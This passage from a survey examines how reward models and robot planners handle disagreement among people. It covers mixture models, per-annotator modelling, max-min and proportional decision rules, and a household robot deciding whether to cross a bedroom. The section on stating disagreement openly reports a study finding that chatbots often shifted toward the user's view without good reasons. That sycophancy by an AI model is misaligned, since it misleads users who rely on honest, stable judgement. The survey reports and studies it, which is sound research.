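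The paper also proves that, with more than three types, any loss that trains a language model directly on such answers and recovers the best average policy has to ignore split votes. This is an argument for excluding them, but its conditions are strict. Each panel must contain one member of each type, which an ordinary panel of three random annotators doesn't, and people must answer with the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the bedroom example, the two groups answer consistently and never agree on a contested trip, so excluding split votes would remove every contested trip.

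The paper's more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data with the averages. This uses every answer but requires training multiple models.

### From separate outputs to juries

Two methods from 2022 shaped much of the later work. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran) introduced one of them, a shared text model with a separate output for each annotator. The shared part learns to represent the text, and each output learns how one annotator judges it. In the bedroom example, the shared part would estimate the minutes saved and the intrusion, and each output would learn one person's *w*.

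Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced jury learning, in which the developer specifies the make-up of a jury and the model predicts how its members would answer. For example, a robotics team could specify a jury of eight day workers and four night workers, whatever their shares of the annotator pool. This makes the choice of whose judgement counts explicit. It can't make up for missing data, though, because a model trained on answers from only two night workers has little basis for predicting how the other night workers on the jury would answer.

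A model with one output per annotator has no output for a new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses this by training one model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons.

### Inferring groups from answers

A team may suspect that its annotators fall into groups without knowing who belongs to which. A mixture model gives each group its own score and estimates the groups' sizes:

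P(A preferred to B) = sum over groups *k* of π_*k* × σ(r_*k*(A) − r_*k*(B))

Here π_*k* is group *k*'s share of the people, r_*k* is its score, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Fitting starts with a guess at each group's score and size. The next step is to work out how likely each person is to belong to each group. Suppose the current guess is 70% with *w* = 1 and 30% with *w* = 3, and people slip on 10% of answers. Someone who refuses one contested trip has a 79% chance of belonging to the *w* = 3 group:

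(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

A second refusal raises this probability to 97%, whereas a single approval would have lowered it from 30% to 5%. The team then refits each group's score, weighting each person's answers by these probabilities, and updates the group sizes. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The final solution can be a poor one, so trying several starting guesses is sensible. The team also has to choose the number of groups, and too few can merge a small minority into a larger group.

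*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a simpler version that assigns every annotator to one cluster and trains a reward model for each cluster. It presents this as a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person.

Sorting people into fixed groups assumes that each person's preferences do not change. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) object that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. They therefore infer the groups from anonymous answers. In their example, people disagree about where a robot should put a banana. The fruit shelf is full, another shelf holds cooked meals, and a third has plenty of room but normally holds toys.

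Because pairwise comparisons can fail to separate the groups, Myers and colleagues ask people to rank several robot trajectories at once. They prove that unlimited rankings of six options are enough to separate two groups, except in unusual cases. Each ranking contains 15 pairwise comparisons by the same person, so it provides much the same information as several linked answers.

### Mixtures tested on text responses

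In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the group weights depend on the prompt, so π_*k* becomes π_*k*(x) for prompt x. They keep an existing reward model fixed and train several small scoring functions, or heads, on top of it. To keep the model from relying on one head, they add a penalty that favours equal weights. In the bedroom example, this penalty would pull a 70/30 split towards 50/50.

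In a second stage, a small network called a router learns from 50 examples per criterion, each with a description of what the user wants. For each example, the method raises the weight of the heads that predicted the preference well:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−loss/*T*)

The setting *T* controls how fast the weights change. When *T* is 1, the calculation is the same one that raised the chance of *w* = 3 from 30% to 79%.

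The researchers tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour. The table gives average accuracy across the criteria.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with router | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The groups in this experiment were criteria, not people. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons, mixed them together and removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed. Training only on contested pairs, the reverse of excluding them, puts a model with a single score at a particular disadvantage. When they trained on a larger general dataset instead, the single model reached 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo reached 81.1%. The results show that a mixture can separate conflicting criteria, but the 16-point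 gain on RPR probably overstates the benefit for ordinary data.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error it can't eliminate when people come from different groups. A mixture doesn't automatically remove that error. It predicts better than a flexible single score only when it has some information about the person answering. Without that information, the best prediction from either is 70% approval for a contested bedroom trip.

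*PrefMoE* (2026) uses a similar mixture to learn robot behaviour from conflicting preferences. The mixture weights depend on the trajectory, so the components may capture different kinds of movement rather than of people.

### Predicting which robot action a person wants

Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, asked individuals what they wanted a robot to do. Twenty people completed a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, empathy, autonomy, experience with robots and trust in them. The researchers kept the ten whose responses differed most. All ten saw the same 1,800 scenes, each with five reasonable actions, and picked one action or several equally good ones. They picked an average of 2.24 actions per scene.

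The study treats differences between participants as preferences and measures noise by having each participant judge 20 of the scenes twice, without being told which ones. A participant's consistency is the share of their choices, whether to select an action or not, that stayed the same. More consistent participants are weighted more heavily in the overall results.

This is a good design, but the appendix that defines the measure gives no consistency figures, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between participants is noise. The weighting also reduces the influence of inconsistent participants only modestly. A participant who selected actions at random, at the average rate, would still be about 51% consistent and would count for more than half as much as a perfectly consistent one. The repeats would be more informative if the researchers compared them with disagreement between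 participants, as in the formula with τ.

The researchers then tested how well 18 vision-language models, which process images and text, predicted each participant's choices. Half of the score measures how closely the predicted set of actions matches the chosen set, and the other half is the share of scenes with at least one match. The table shows MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which had the highest overall score.

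| Participant | No profile | Full profile | Best of ten profile settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 66.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| 6 | 69.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 7 | 63.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 73.5 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| 9 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 64.8 |
| 10 | 68.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Unweighted average | 65.4 | 71.7 | 74.4 |

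The paper's main comparison uses the last column, which gives each participant's best result among nine single traits and the full profile. With a real robot, no one would know in advance which setting would work best. Using the full profile alone for everyone, the average gain falls from 9 points to about 6, and predictions for participants 3 and 9 get worse.

The scoring also favours long lists. A model that named all five actions every time would always have a match and score between about 77 and 81 overall, more than any model in the study. Some of the gain from profiles may therefore come from models naming more actions. In the paper's case study of a wheelchair user at a tourist attraction, the model names one action without a profile and three with one. Giving models another participant's profile would show how much of the gain depends on the right person's traits.

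Past choices seem to help as well. Scores rose when the models saw 20 of a participant's earlier answers. In another test, a language model used the prediction errors on 100 scenes to write advice about the participant. On 850 new scenes, five models scored between 1.4 and 8.9 points higher with this advice than with the best profile setting. The same problem with long lists may affect these gains, but if a robot already collects its users' answers, using those answers is easier to justify than giving a personality test.

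### People with unusual opinions

An annotator model could be accurate on average but inaccurate for minorities. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 46 English datasets of text ratings, using 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings from people's past answers. It measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who rated the same texts, and what share of the texts the annotator skipped.

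| Change in an annotator | Change in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees more with others (by one standard deviation) | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Rates fewer texts (by one standard deviation) | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

The errors are squared and scaled so that 1 is the square of the full rating range. An increase of 0.025 in squared error would raise a typical error of 20 points on a 100-point scale to about 25 points. Predictions were clearly worse for people who often disagreed with others, and rating more texts did not significantly improve predictions.

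Some of the algorithms just predict an average, which suits people with common opinions. However, the result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms, including the averaging algorithms.

More sophisticated models can have the same bias when they handle sparse data by partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average. *PEBS* (2026) uses this method to correct for differences in how raters use a 100-point scale. Suppose a model gives equal weight to a person's own answers and the population average. The average *w* is 1.6, so the model would estimate 1.3 for someone whose rate is 1 and 2.3 for someone whose rate is 3. The error is 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. Pulling each person's estimate towards their likely group's average would reduce this problem, provided that the model has found the group.

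Some of the extra error in the study may come from careless annotators rather than people with sincere minority views. Careless annotators also disagree with others often, and no model can predict their random clicks.

The finding about the number of ratings is also only correlational, because it compares people who happened to rate different numbers of texts, and the researchers didn't remove anyone's ratings to test the effect. Extra ratings of uncontroversial texts may reveal little about a person. Still, the study suggests that a team can't count on more data alone to fix poor predictions for minorities. Questions that the likely groups would answer differently should help more, and the team should report errors for each person or group.

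Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should focus on guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise accuracy, but if they impose one standard, they would do so by removing the differences that an annotator model is supposed to learn.

### Privacy, cost and stereotypes

Linking a person's answers makes the data more sensitive. In a household, a high *w* might reveal that someone sleeps during the day or is ill. Lowmanstone and colleagues think that people who withhold ratings are unlikely to get much worse predictions, but acknowledge that a correlation can't confirm this. In the bedroom example, withholding answers would worsen predictions more for the minority, because the best guess without any information about a person is the larger group's value, *w* = 1, which is wrong for everyone in the smaller group.

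The compute and storage needed depend mainly on how much of the model people share. Separate reward models need a lot of both, while MiCRo's heads add little to an existing model. In the bedroom example, the model needs only one extra number per person. Collecting the answers may take more work, since asking 1,000 people five questions each means collecting 5,000 answers.

Demographic labels can easily turn into stereotypes when they are used as a substitute for modelling individual annotators. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may exaggerate differences between groups beyond what the groups' members report. *RobotEQ 3.0* also gives reason for caution about predicting choices from personal traits. Across 45 pairs of participants, people with similar trust in robots tended to choose similar actions, but people with similar extraversion tended to choose different ones. When the model Qwen3-VL-4B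 was given only participant 3's openness to experience, its score for that person fell from 46 to 25.

A group label is safer as a starting guess that a person's own answers can override. Suppose 60% of night workers have *w* = 3. Assuming *w* = 3 for all of them would be wrong for 40%. If people give the wrong answer 10% of the time, a single approval of a contested trip lowers the chance that a night worker has *w* = 3 from 60% to 14%, and a refusal raises it to 93%.

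Gârbacea argues that personalised chatbots can serve people with minority preferences better without making things worse for anyone else, but also warns of filter bubbles, manipulation and models that lock in old values. The benefit is harder to achieve when a robot's route affects several people. The answers a robot learns from can also go out of date. Someone who accepted the shortcut last year may now have a baby, so the household needs an easy way to correct or delete what the robot has learned.

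For a household of four, asking everyone five questions would take a few minutes and wouldn't require a personality test. Keeping the answers secret would be harder, because if the robot stops using the shortcut only when one person is at home, the others can guess who objected.

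## Choosing a plan when people disagree

Even if everyone in the household has answered, and the robot's model correctly predicts what each of them would say about any trip, the robot still has to choose whether to go through the bedroom or round it. Unlike a chatbot's answer to one user, the robot's route or cleaning schedule affects everyone at home, including people who never gave it an instruction.

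The robot therefore needs a decision rule, which may be implicit. *COMMET* (2025) concerns home robots that get stuck partway through a task, for example because another person is using the space the robot needs. GPT-4o learns the user's preferences from five earlier cases, then predicts which solution the user would choose, so the other person's interests count only as much as the user wants them to. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) argues that a robot serving several people must learn each person's values and resolve conflicts between them, perhaps through a hierarchy of control or ownership.

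### Three rules for the shortcut

A trip that saves *t* minutes and causes *d* units of intrusion is worth *t* − *wd* minutes to a person with exchange rate *w*. Going round is worth 0 minutes. As before, 70% of people have *w* = 1 and 30% have *w* = 3.

Under majority rule, the robot takes the shortcut if most people gain from it. Under average utility, it takes the shortcut if the average gain is above zero, which happens when *t* is more than 1.6*d*. A third rule protects the worst-off person by comparing the lowest value anyone gets from each plan. The robot then takes the shortcut only if the *w* = 3 group gains too.

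| Decision rule | Shortcut when *t*/*d* exceeds | Choice at *t*/*d* = 1.3 | Choice at *t*/*d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Average utility | 1.6 | Go round | Shortcut |
| Protect the worst-off | 3 | Go round | Go round |

With 1 unit of intrusion and *t*/*d* = 1.3, each person in the larger group gains 0.3 minutes from a trip and each person in the smaller group loses 1.7, an average loss of 0.3 minutes. At *t*/*d* = 2, each person in the larger group gains 1 minute and each person in the smaller group loses 1, an average gain of 0.4 minutes.

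Every rule gives awkward results. Just above *t*/*d* = 1, 30% of people lose almost 2 minutes each under majority rule, while the others gain almost nothing. At *t*/*d* = 2.9, protecting the worst-off makes 70% of people give up 1.9 minutes each to spare the rest the equivalent of 0.1 minutes. Maximizing average utility avoids both problems, but at *t*/*d* = 1.7 the same 30% lose 1.3 minutes on every trip without compensation.

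Maximising average utility can favour an extreme option over a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values only the medium summary, at 1. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, while the medium one averages 1. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group instead selects the medium summary, which every group values at 1.

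### Comparing one person's minute with another's

Using the 1.6 threshold means assuming that a minute matters equally to everyone, which we can't check from people's answers. Someone with *w* = 3 may mind intrusion three times as much as the others, or may care only a third as much about time. In the second case, it makes more sense to measure the trip in units of intrusion, as *t*/*w* − *d*. The average is then 0.8*t* − *d*, and the threshold falls to 1.25. At *t*/*d* = 1.3, the robot would then take the shortcut, although no one's answers to questions about trips would change.

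Majority rule avoids this problem because it uses only each person's yes or no. Protecting the worst-off keeps its threshold of 3 under both measures, but it depends on where each person's scale starts. Suppose someone in the larger group is waiting for painkillers and starts at −10. On a trip that saves 2 minutes for 1 unit of intrusion, the shortcut moves the person in pain to −9 and the sleeper from 0 to −1. The person in pain is worst off under either plan, so under this rule the robot should now go through the bedroom.

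A team can also choose a rule between average utility and full protection of the worst-off. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of such rules:

W = [(1/*n*) × sum of *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility, *n* is the number of people, and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. At α = 1, the formula becomes the *n*th root of the product of the utilities. An α of 0 gives the average. As α grows, the rule gives more weight to people who do badly, until only the worst-off person counts. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that utilities are comparable between people.

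The starting point matters here too. Suppose going round is worth 10 to each of ten people, and the shortcut is worth 11 to seven of them and 9 to the other three. The robot takes the shortcut if α is below about 8.4. If going round is worth 2 instead, and the gains and losses stay the same, the cut-off drops to about 1.56. Choosing α therefore settles the rule only if the developer also fixes the starting point.

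### What the formal results establish

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for protecting the worst-off group. It first proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when a system is trained with one reward function for everyone rather than for that group alone. This bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

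The published bound leaves out a square that the proof requires, so it states a larger minimum loss than the proof supports. The direction of the result still holds. But any single plan leaves a similar loss if the groups have different ideal plans. For example, the robot can't go both through the bedroom and round it. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect one plan to suit everyone perfectly, but it doesn't show that protecting the worst-off is the right response.

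The method sorts annotators into groups, trains a reward function for each, and repeatedly improves the system for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter language model with users simulated by GPT-4. One group wanted responses that a young schoolchild could understand, and the other wanted ones that only a specialist could. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, a single reward model for both groups predicted 42% of the minority's choices, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size.

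GPT-4 then compared the trained systems' responses with those of the original model. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the system won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The max-min version won 57.5% and 60%, respectively. Two other pairs of preferences gave a similar pattern. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the minority seems to have gained without much loss to the majority.

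That result may not carry over to robots. In a small extra demonstration, a vehicle in a grid world delivered goods to two groups, and the max-min route served both. The vehicle could visit one group after the other, but a robot has to either go through the bedroom or avoid it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* raises a more basic objection to max-min. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores leaves their predicted answers unchanged, but it can change who counts as worst off. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's scores ranks the options the same way whatever constant we add to each person's scores. In the bedroom example, we avoided the problem by setting the longer route at 0 for everyone, but the painkiller case shows that this is a substantive choice.

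The paper recommends the ordinary average of people's scores, which a team can learn only if it knows which answers came from the same person. Even then, averaging implicitly gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model gives them larger score gaps. These people may simply be more careful, rather than care more about the outcome.

### Giving each group its share

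Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest choosing at random, with probabilities that reflect people's support. If 70% prefer the shortcut and 30% prefer the longer route, the robot takes the shortcut 70% of the time. They set out four requirements, or axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** Moving an option up in people's rankings must not lower its probability.
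- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option must get at least as much probability.
- **Proportional representation.** Each option must get at least a certain fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- **Bounded robustness.** A limit that depends on a group's size must restrict how far the group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting.

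The paper's method calculates *u*, each option's lowest share of the vote against any rival, and chooses the option with probability proportional to *u*. Everyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every comparison, so *u* can't be lower than its share of first choices. It can be higher, because we can't always tell from comparisons alone how many people rank an option first. Under the paper's robustness bound, a group making up 30% of voters can never raise its favourite's probability above 65% by lying about its preferences.

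Proportional choice conflicts with majority rule. If an option beats every rival in a majority vote, majority rule gives it a probability of 1, so a rival that 30% of people rank first gets 0. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that gradually shifts probability towards the majority's choice as it increases. Each option's probability is proportional to *u* × exp(β*u*). If people split 70/30 between two options, the more popular option gets a probability of 70% at β = 0 and about 95% at β = 5.

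One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film chosen by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but RLHF gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. At its most proportional, the new method beat a random choice in only 60% of comparisons, but gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. The new method's advantage in proportionality was less clear in a test on language models with simulated annotators. It was more proportional than DPO on one of three pairs of preferences, about equal on another and less proportional on the third.

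A lottery is a poor way to plan a single errand. For the three plans in the section on pooled training, it would send the robot through the bedroom (plan A) 70% of the time and by the hall (plan B) 30% of the time. The average value would be −1.33, compared with 0.93 for always choosing B. Proportional choice makes more sense when the same people face the same decision repeatedly and nobody suffers serious harm, such as when a household chooses which room the robot cleans first. A fixed rota would give the same shares, and people could plan around it.

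### Asking and waiting

The robot could ask the people affected before it chooses a plan. Suppose only one person will notice the trip, and the robot's only information is that there is a 70% chance this person has *w* = 1. If the trip saves 2 minutes for 1 unit of intrusion, the robot's best choice without asking is the shortcut, which has an expected gain of 0.4 minutes. Asking lets it take the shortcut only when the person approves, which raises the expected gain to 0.7 minutes. The answer is therefore worth 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds. At *t*/*d* = 1.3, it is worth about 13 seconds. If the time and annoyance of being asked outweigh this benefit, the robot shouldn't ask.

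Asking is impractical when the person is asleep, because the question would itself disturb them. It is also impractical when people are out or can't understand the question, when a car has only a second to react, or when hundreds of passengers share a station. Households can often agree on rules in advance, such as that the robot never enters through a closed door. When several people are present, asking may only confirm that they disagree.

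*Robots That Take Initiative* treats questions and explanations as actions that a robot can plan alongside its movements. The robot asks questions to correct its own beliefs about what people value, and gives explanations to correct people's beliefs about the situation. It could even open a cabinet to show someone what is inside, but this helps only when the dispute is about facts.

The robot can also defer, by waiting or by leaving the decision to someone. Waiting isn't neutral, because at *t*/*d* = 2 the larger group loses a minute for each unit of intrusion avoided. Leaving the decision to the owner, or to whoever sleeps in the room, is also a decision rule, and the household should know about it.

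A reversible first step can give people more time to decide. If a robot is clearing out a storage room and nobody agrees on what to keep, it can put the disputed boxes in the hall instead of taking them to the tip. This takes up space and requires a second trip. The approach works less well in the bedroom, because the robot can leave but can't undo waking someone or seeing something private.

### Looking for a plan that more people accept

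Sometimes a better option removes most of the conflict. Suppose the fast trip saves 2 minutes and causes 1 unit of intrusion, while a slower, quieter trip saves 1.3 minutes and causes 0.4 units. Compared with going round, the larger group gains 1 minute from the fast trip and 0.9 from the quiet one, while the smaller group loses 1 minute from the fast trip and gains 0.1 from the quiet one. Maximising average utility and protecting the worst-off both favour the quiet trip, but majority rule selects the fast one because the larger group slightly prefers it.

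Bakker and colleagues ran an early version of this search with text. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in groups of four or five, and asked for written opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model proposed 16 statements for each group. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, and the system picked the one with the best predicted result for the group. Participants preferred these statements to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. Members whose opinions the researchers silently left out were more likely to dissent.

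The choice of welfare rule made no reliable difference to average or minimum agreement. This could mean that the rule matters less when the candidates are good, although a null result is weak evidence for that. A statement can also gain support by being vague, which a route can't do. In one published example, a participant wanted lower speed limits because of pollution and deaths, but the group's statement called the current limits appropriate and suggested teaching people about pollution.

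Searching takes time and money. Each session took 45 minutes to an hour, and the study cost about £46,000. A household robot would instead rely on stored predictions for each person and use more computation to generate routes. The search can still fail, and the robot would then need one of the other rules.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, weigh people's reasons as well as their preferences. In their case study, a robot helps with a frailty assessment on which a caregiver and a care recipient have conflicting preferences. Each argument starts with a score τ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the arguments that support it and subtracts those that attack it, which gives E:

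- If E is above 0, strength = τ + (1 − τ) × E²/(1 + E²)
- Otherwise, strength = τ − τ × E²/(1 + E²)

Suppose "take the shortcut" starts with a strength of 0.5. An argument with strength 0.8 supports it because someone needs medicine, and an argument with strength 0.6 attacks it because someone is asleep. E is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the final strength is 0.52. If the robot then sees that the sleeper has woken, the attack's strength might fall to 0.1, which raises the final strength to 0.66. The robot can update its decision without retraining, and anyone can check which reason changed it.

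The household still has to set the starting scores, which strongly influence which plan is chosen, as a decision rule would. Supporting arguments also add up, so a person who can give five reasons may prevail over someone who can give only one. That is a problem if the caregiver is more articulate than the person receiving care.

### Stating the disagreement openly

A system can also tell people that they disagree. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that combining people's preferences is not enough, because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. They want a chatbot to point out the limits of its view, mention conflicts between values, and change its position for good reasons but not under pressure. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models often shifted towards the user's view and rarely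 gave good reasons for the change.

A robot could explain that it is taking the shortcut because someone needs medicine, and that another person has objected. The explanation makes the rule easier to challenge, but it takes time and may reveal who objected. The robot still has to choose a route, and if it agreed with whoever spoke last, it would change its route after every complaint.

### Household scenes and robot planners

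*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested how models choose when values conflict in a home. Each of its 8,707 scenes has an image from the robot's viewpoint, a task description and several possible actions. In one scene, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop the floor so that nobody slips, or it can comfort her.

Language models wrote the benchmark's scenes, the actions and the reactions of everyone affected, so it contains no judgements from the people in these scenes. Another model then extracted the value behind each action from those reactions. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering, and one spent about 30 hours reviewing the images. The results therefore show how models choose among machine-written options, but can't show what a household would want.

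Ten models used in robotics, most of them small, tended to choose actions that protected people's safety or fitted in with their routines, and chose privacy less often. Han and colleagues told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65–80% of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13–25% of the time when it didn't. Random choice would have scored about 20%. A model that ignored the instruction would have scored close to zero in the unmatched cases, so the instruction had some effect, but far too little for a household to rely on.

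Models struggled partly because they did not always recognise which action served which value. But even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16–29% of the time. Training raised one 2-billion-parameter model's score from 18% to 78% on conflicting instructions in new scenes from the same benchmark. A team that lets users choose a rule should therefore test whether the planner follows it, especially when the rule goes against the model's usual choice.

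### Favourite actions and acceptable ones

For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 short descriptions of situations that a companion robot might face at home, such as a user who is upset but concentrating on work. For each one, participants saw a list of feasible actions, marked which were appropriate or inappropriate, and picked the one they would most want. One hundred people each judged 40 situations, in Chinese, which gave 12 to 28 responses per situation.

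In one situation, a robot has a low battery and a task that starts in 25 minutes. Of 17 participants, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to charge, and 12 thought it appropriate for it to keep the user company quietly. Eleven made charging their first choice and only one chose quiet company, so recording only first choices would make quiet company look almost unwanted.

The researchers also had seven language models answer under 16 different personality descriptions, and tested whether the models' votes predicted individual people's answers:

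| Method | Matches the person's first choice | Person finds it appropriate | Person finds it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Most common first choice in other situations | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Vote by GPT-5.6-sol's 16 personalities | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Vote by all seven models | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

People disagreed, so no method that picks one action per situation could match more than 49.1% of their first choices. The models came fairly close to that limit, and more than 80% of their choices were acceptable to the person. For a shared robot, the action that the fewest people find inappropriate may be a better target than the most popular first choice.

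The models' answers varied less than people's, so sixteen invented personalities are a poor substitute for asking a household. With equal numbers of responses, people gave an average of 4.68 different first choices per situation, while the models' averages ranged from 2.06 to 3.46.

Some of the disagreement between people may not reflect stable preferences. Each participant saw one situation twice, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times. Xu and colleagues note that a single repeat isn't enough to distinguish inattention from changing preferences. On average, the most popular action got 51.5% of first choices. With that share, two different people would make the same choice between about 27% and 50% of the time, so participants may have agreed with themselves no more often than with each other.

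### Who should set the rule

Developers have good reason to set some rules themselves. They can test the whole system, rule out dangerous plans and spare buyers from choosing a value for α. But one company's default then applies in thousands of homes the company knows little about. Privacy had a low priority in Han and colleagues' tests, which shows how a model can have a default that nobody in the household picked.

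Users know who works nights and which door is off limits, and a household can agree on an unusual rule that suits it. But the person who sets up the robot may also be the one who gains most from a shortcut. Caregivers and doctors may also want to protect someone's well-being or independence against that person's own wishes. *Robots That Take Initiative* calls this a genuine ethical problem, which a settings menu won't solve.

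A public process could represent people outside the home, such as pedestrians who share a pavement with delivery robots. But it is slow and expensive, and a public majority can overrule a minority as easily as a household can. It would also be poorly suited to private decisions, such as who may enter a bedroom. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whose idea of a "principled" change of mind their scoring method reflects, and a public body would face the same question about its idea of a fair rule.

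The most defensible arrangement is for public rules to limit what robots may do to bystanders and for households to choose among the remaining plans, with extra weight for the person whose room or body the plan affects. Developers should state the default rule plainly and show that the planner follows changes to it. They still have to decide what the robot does on its first night. Going round the bedroom until the household has discussed it takes a few minutes longer, while going through it may wake someone who wasn't consulted.
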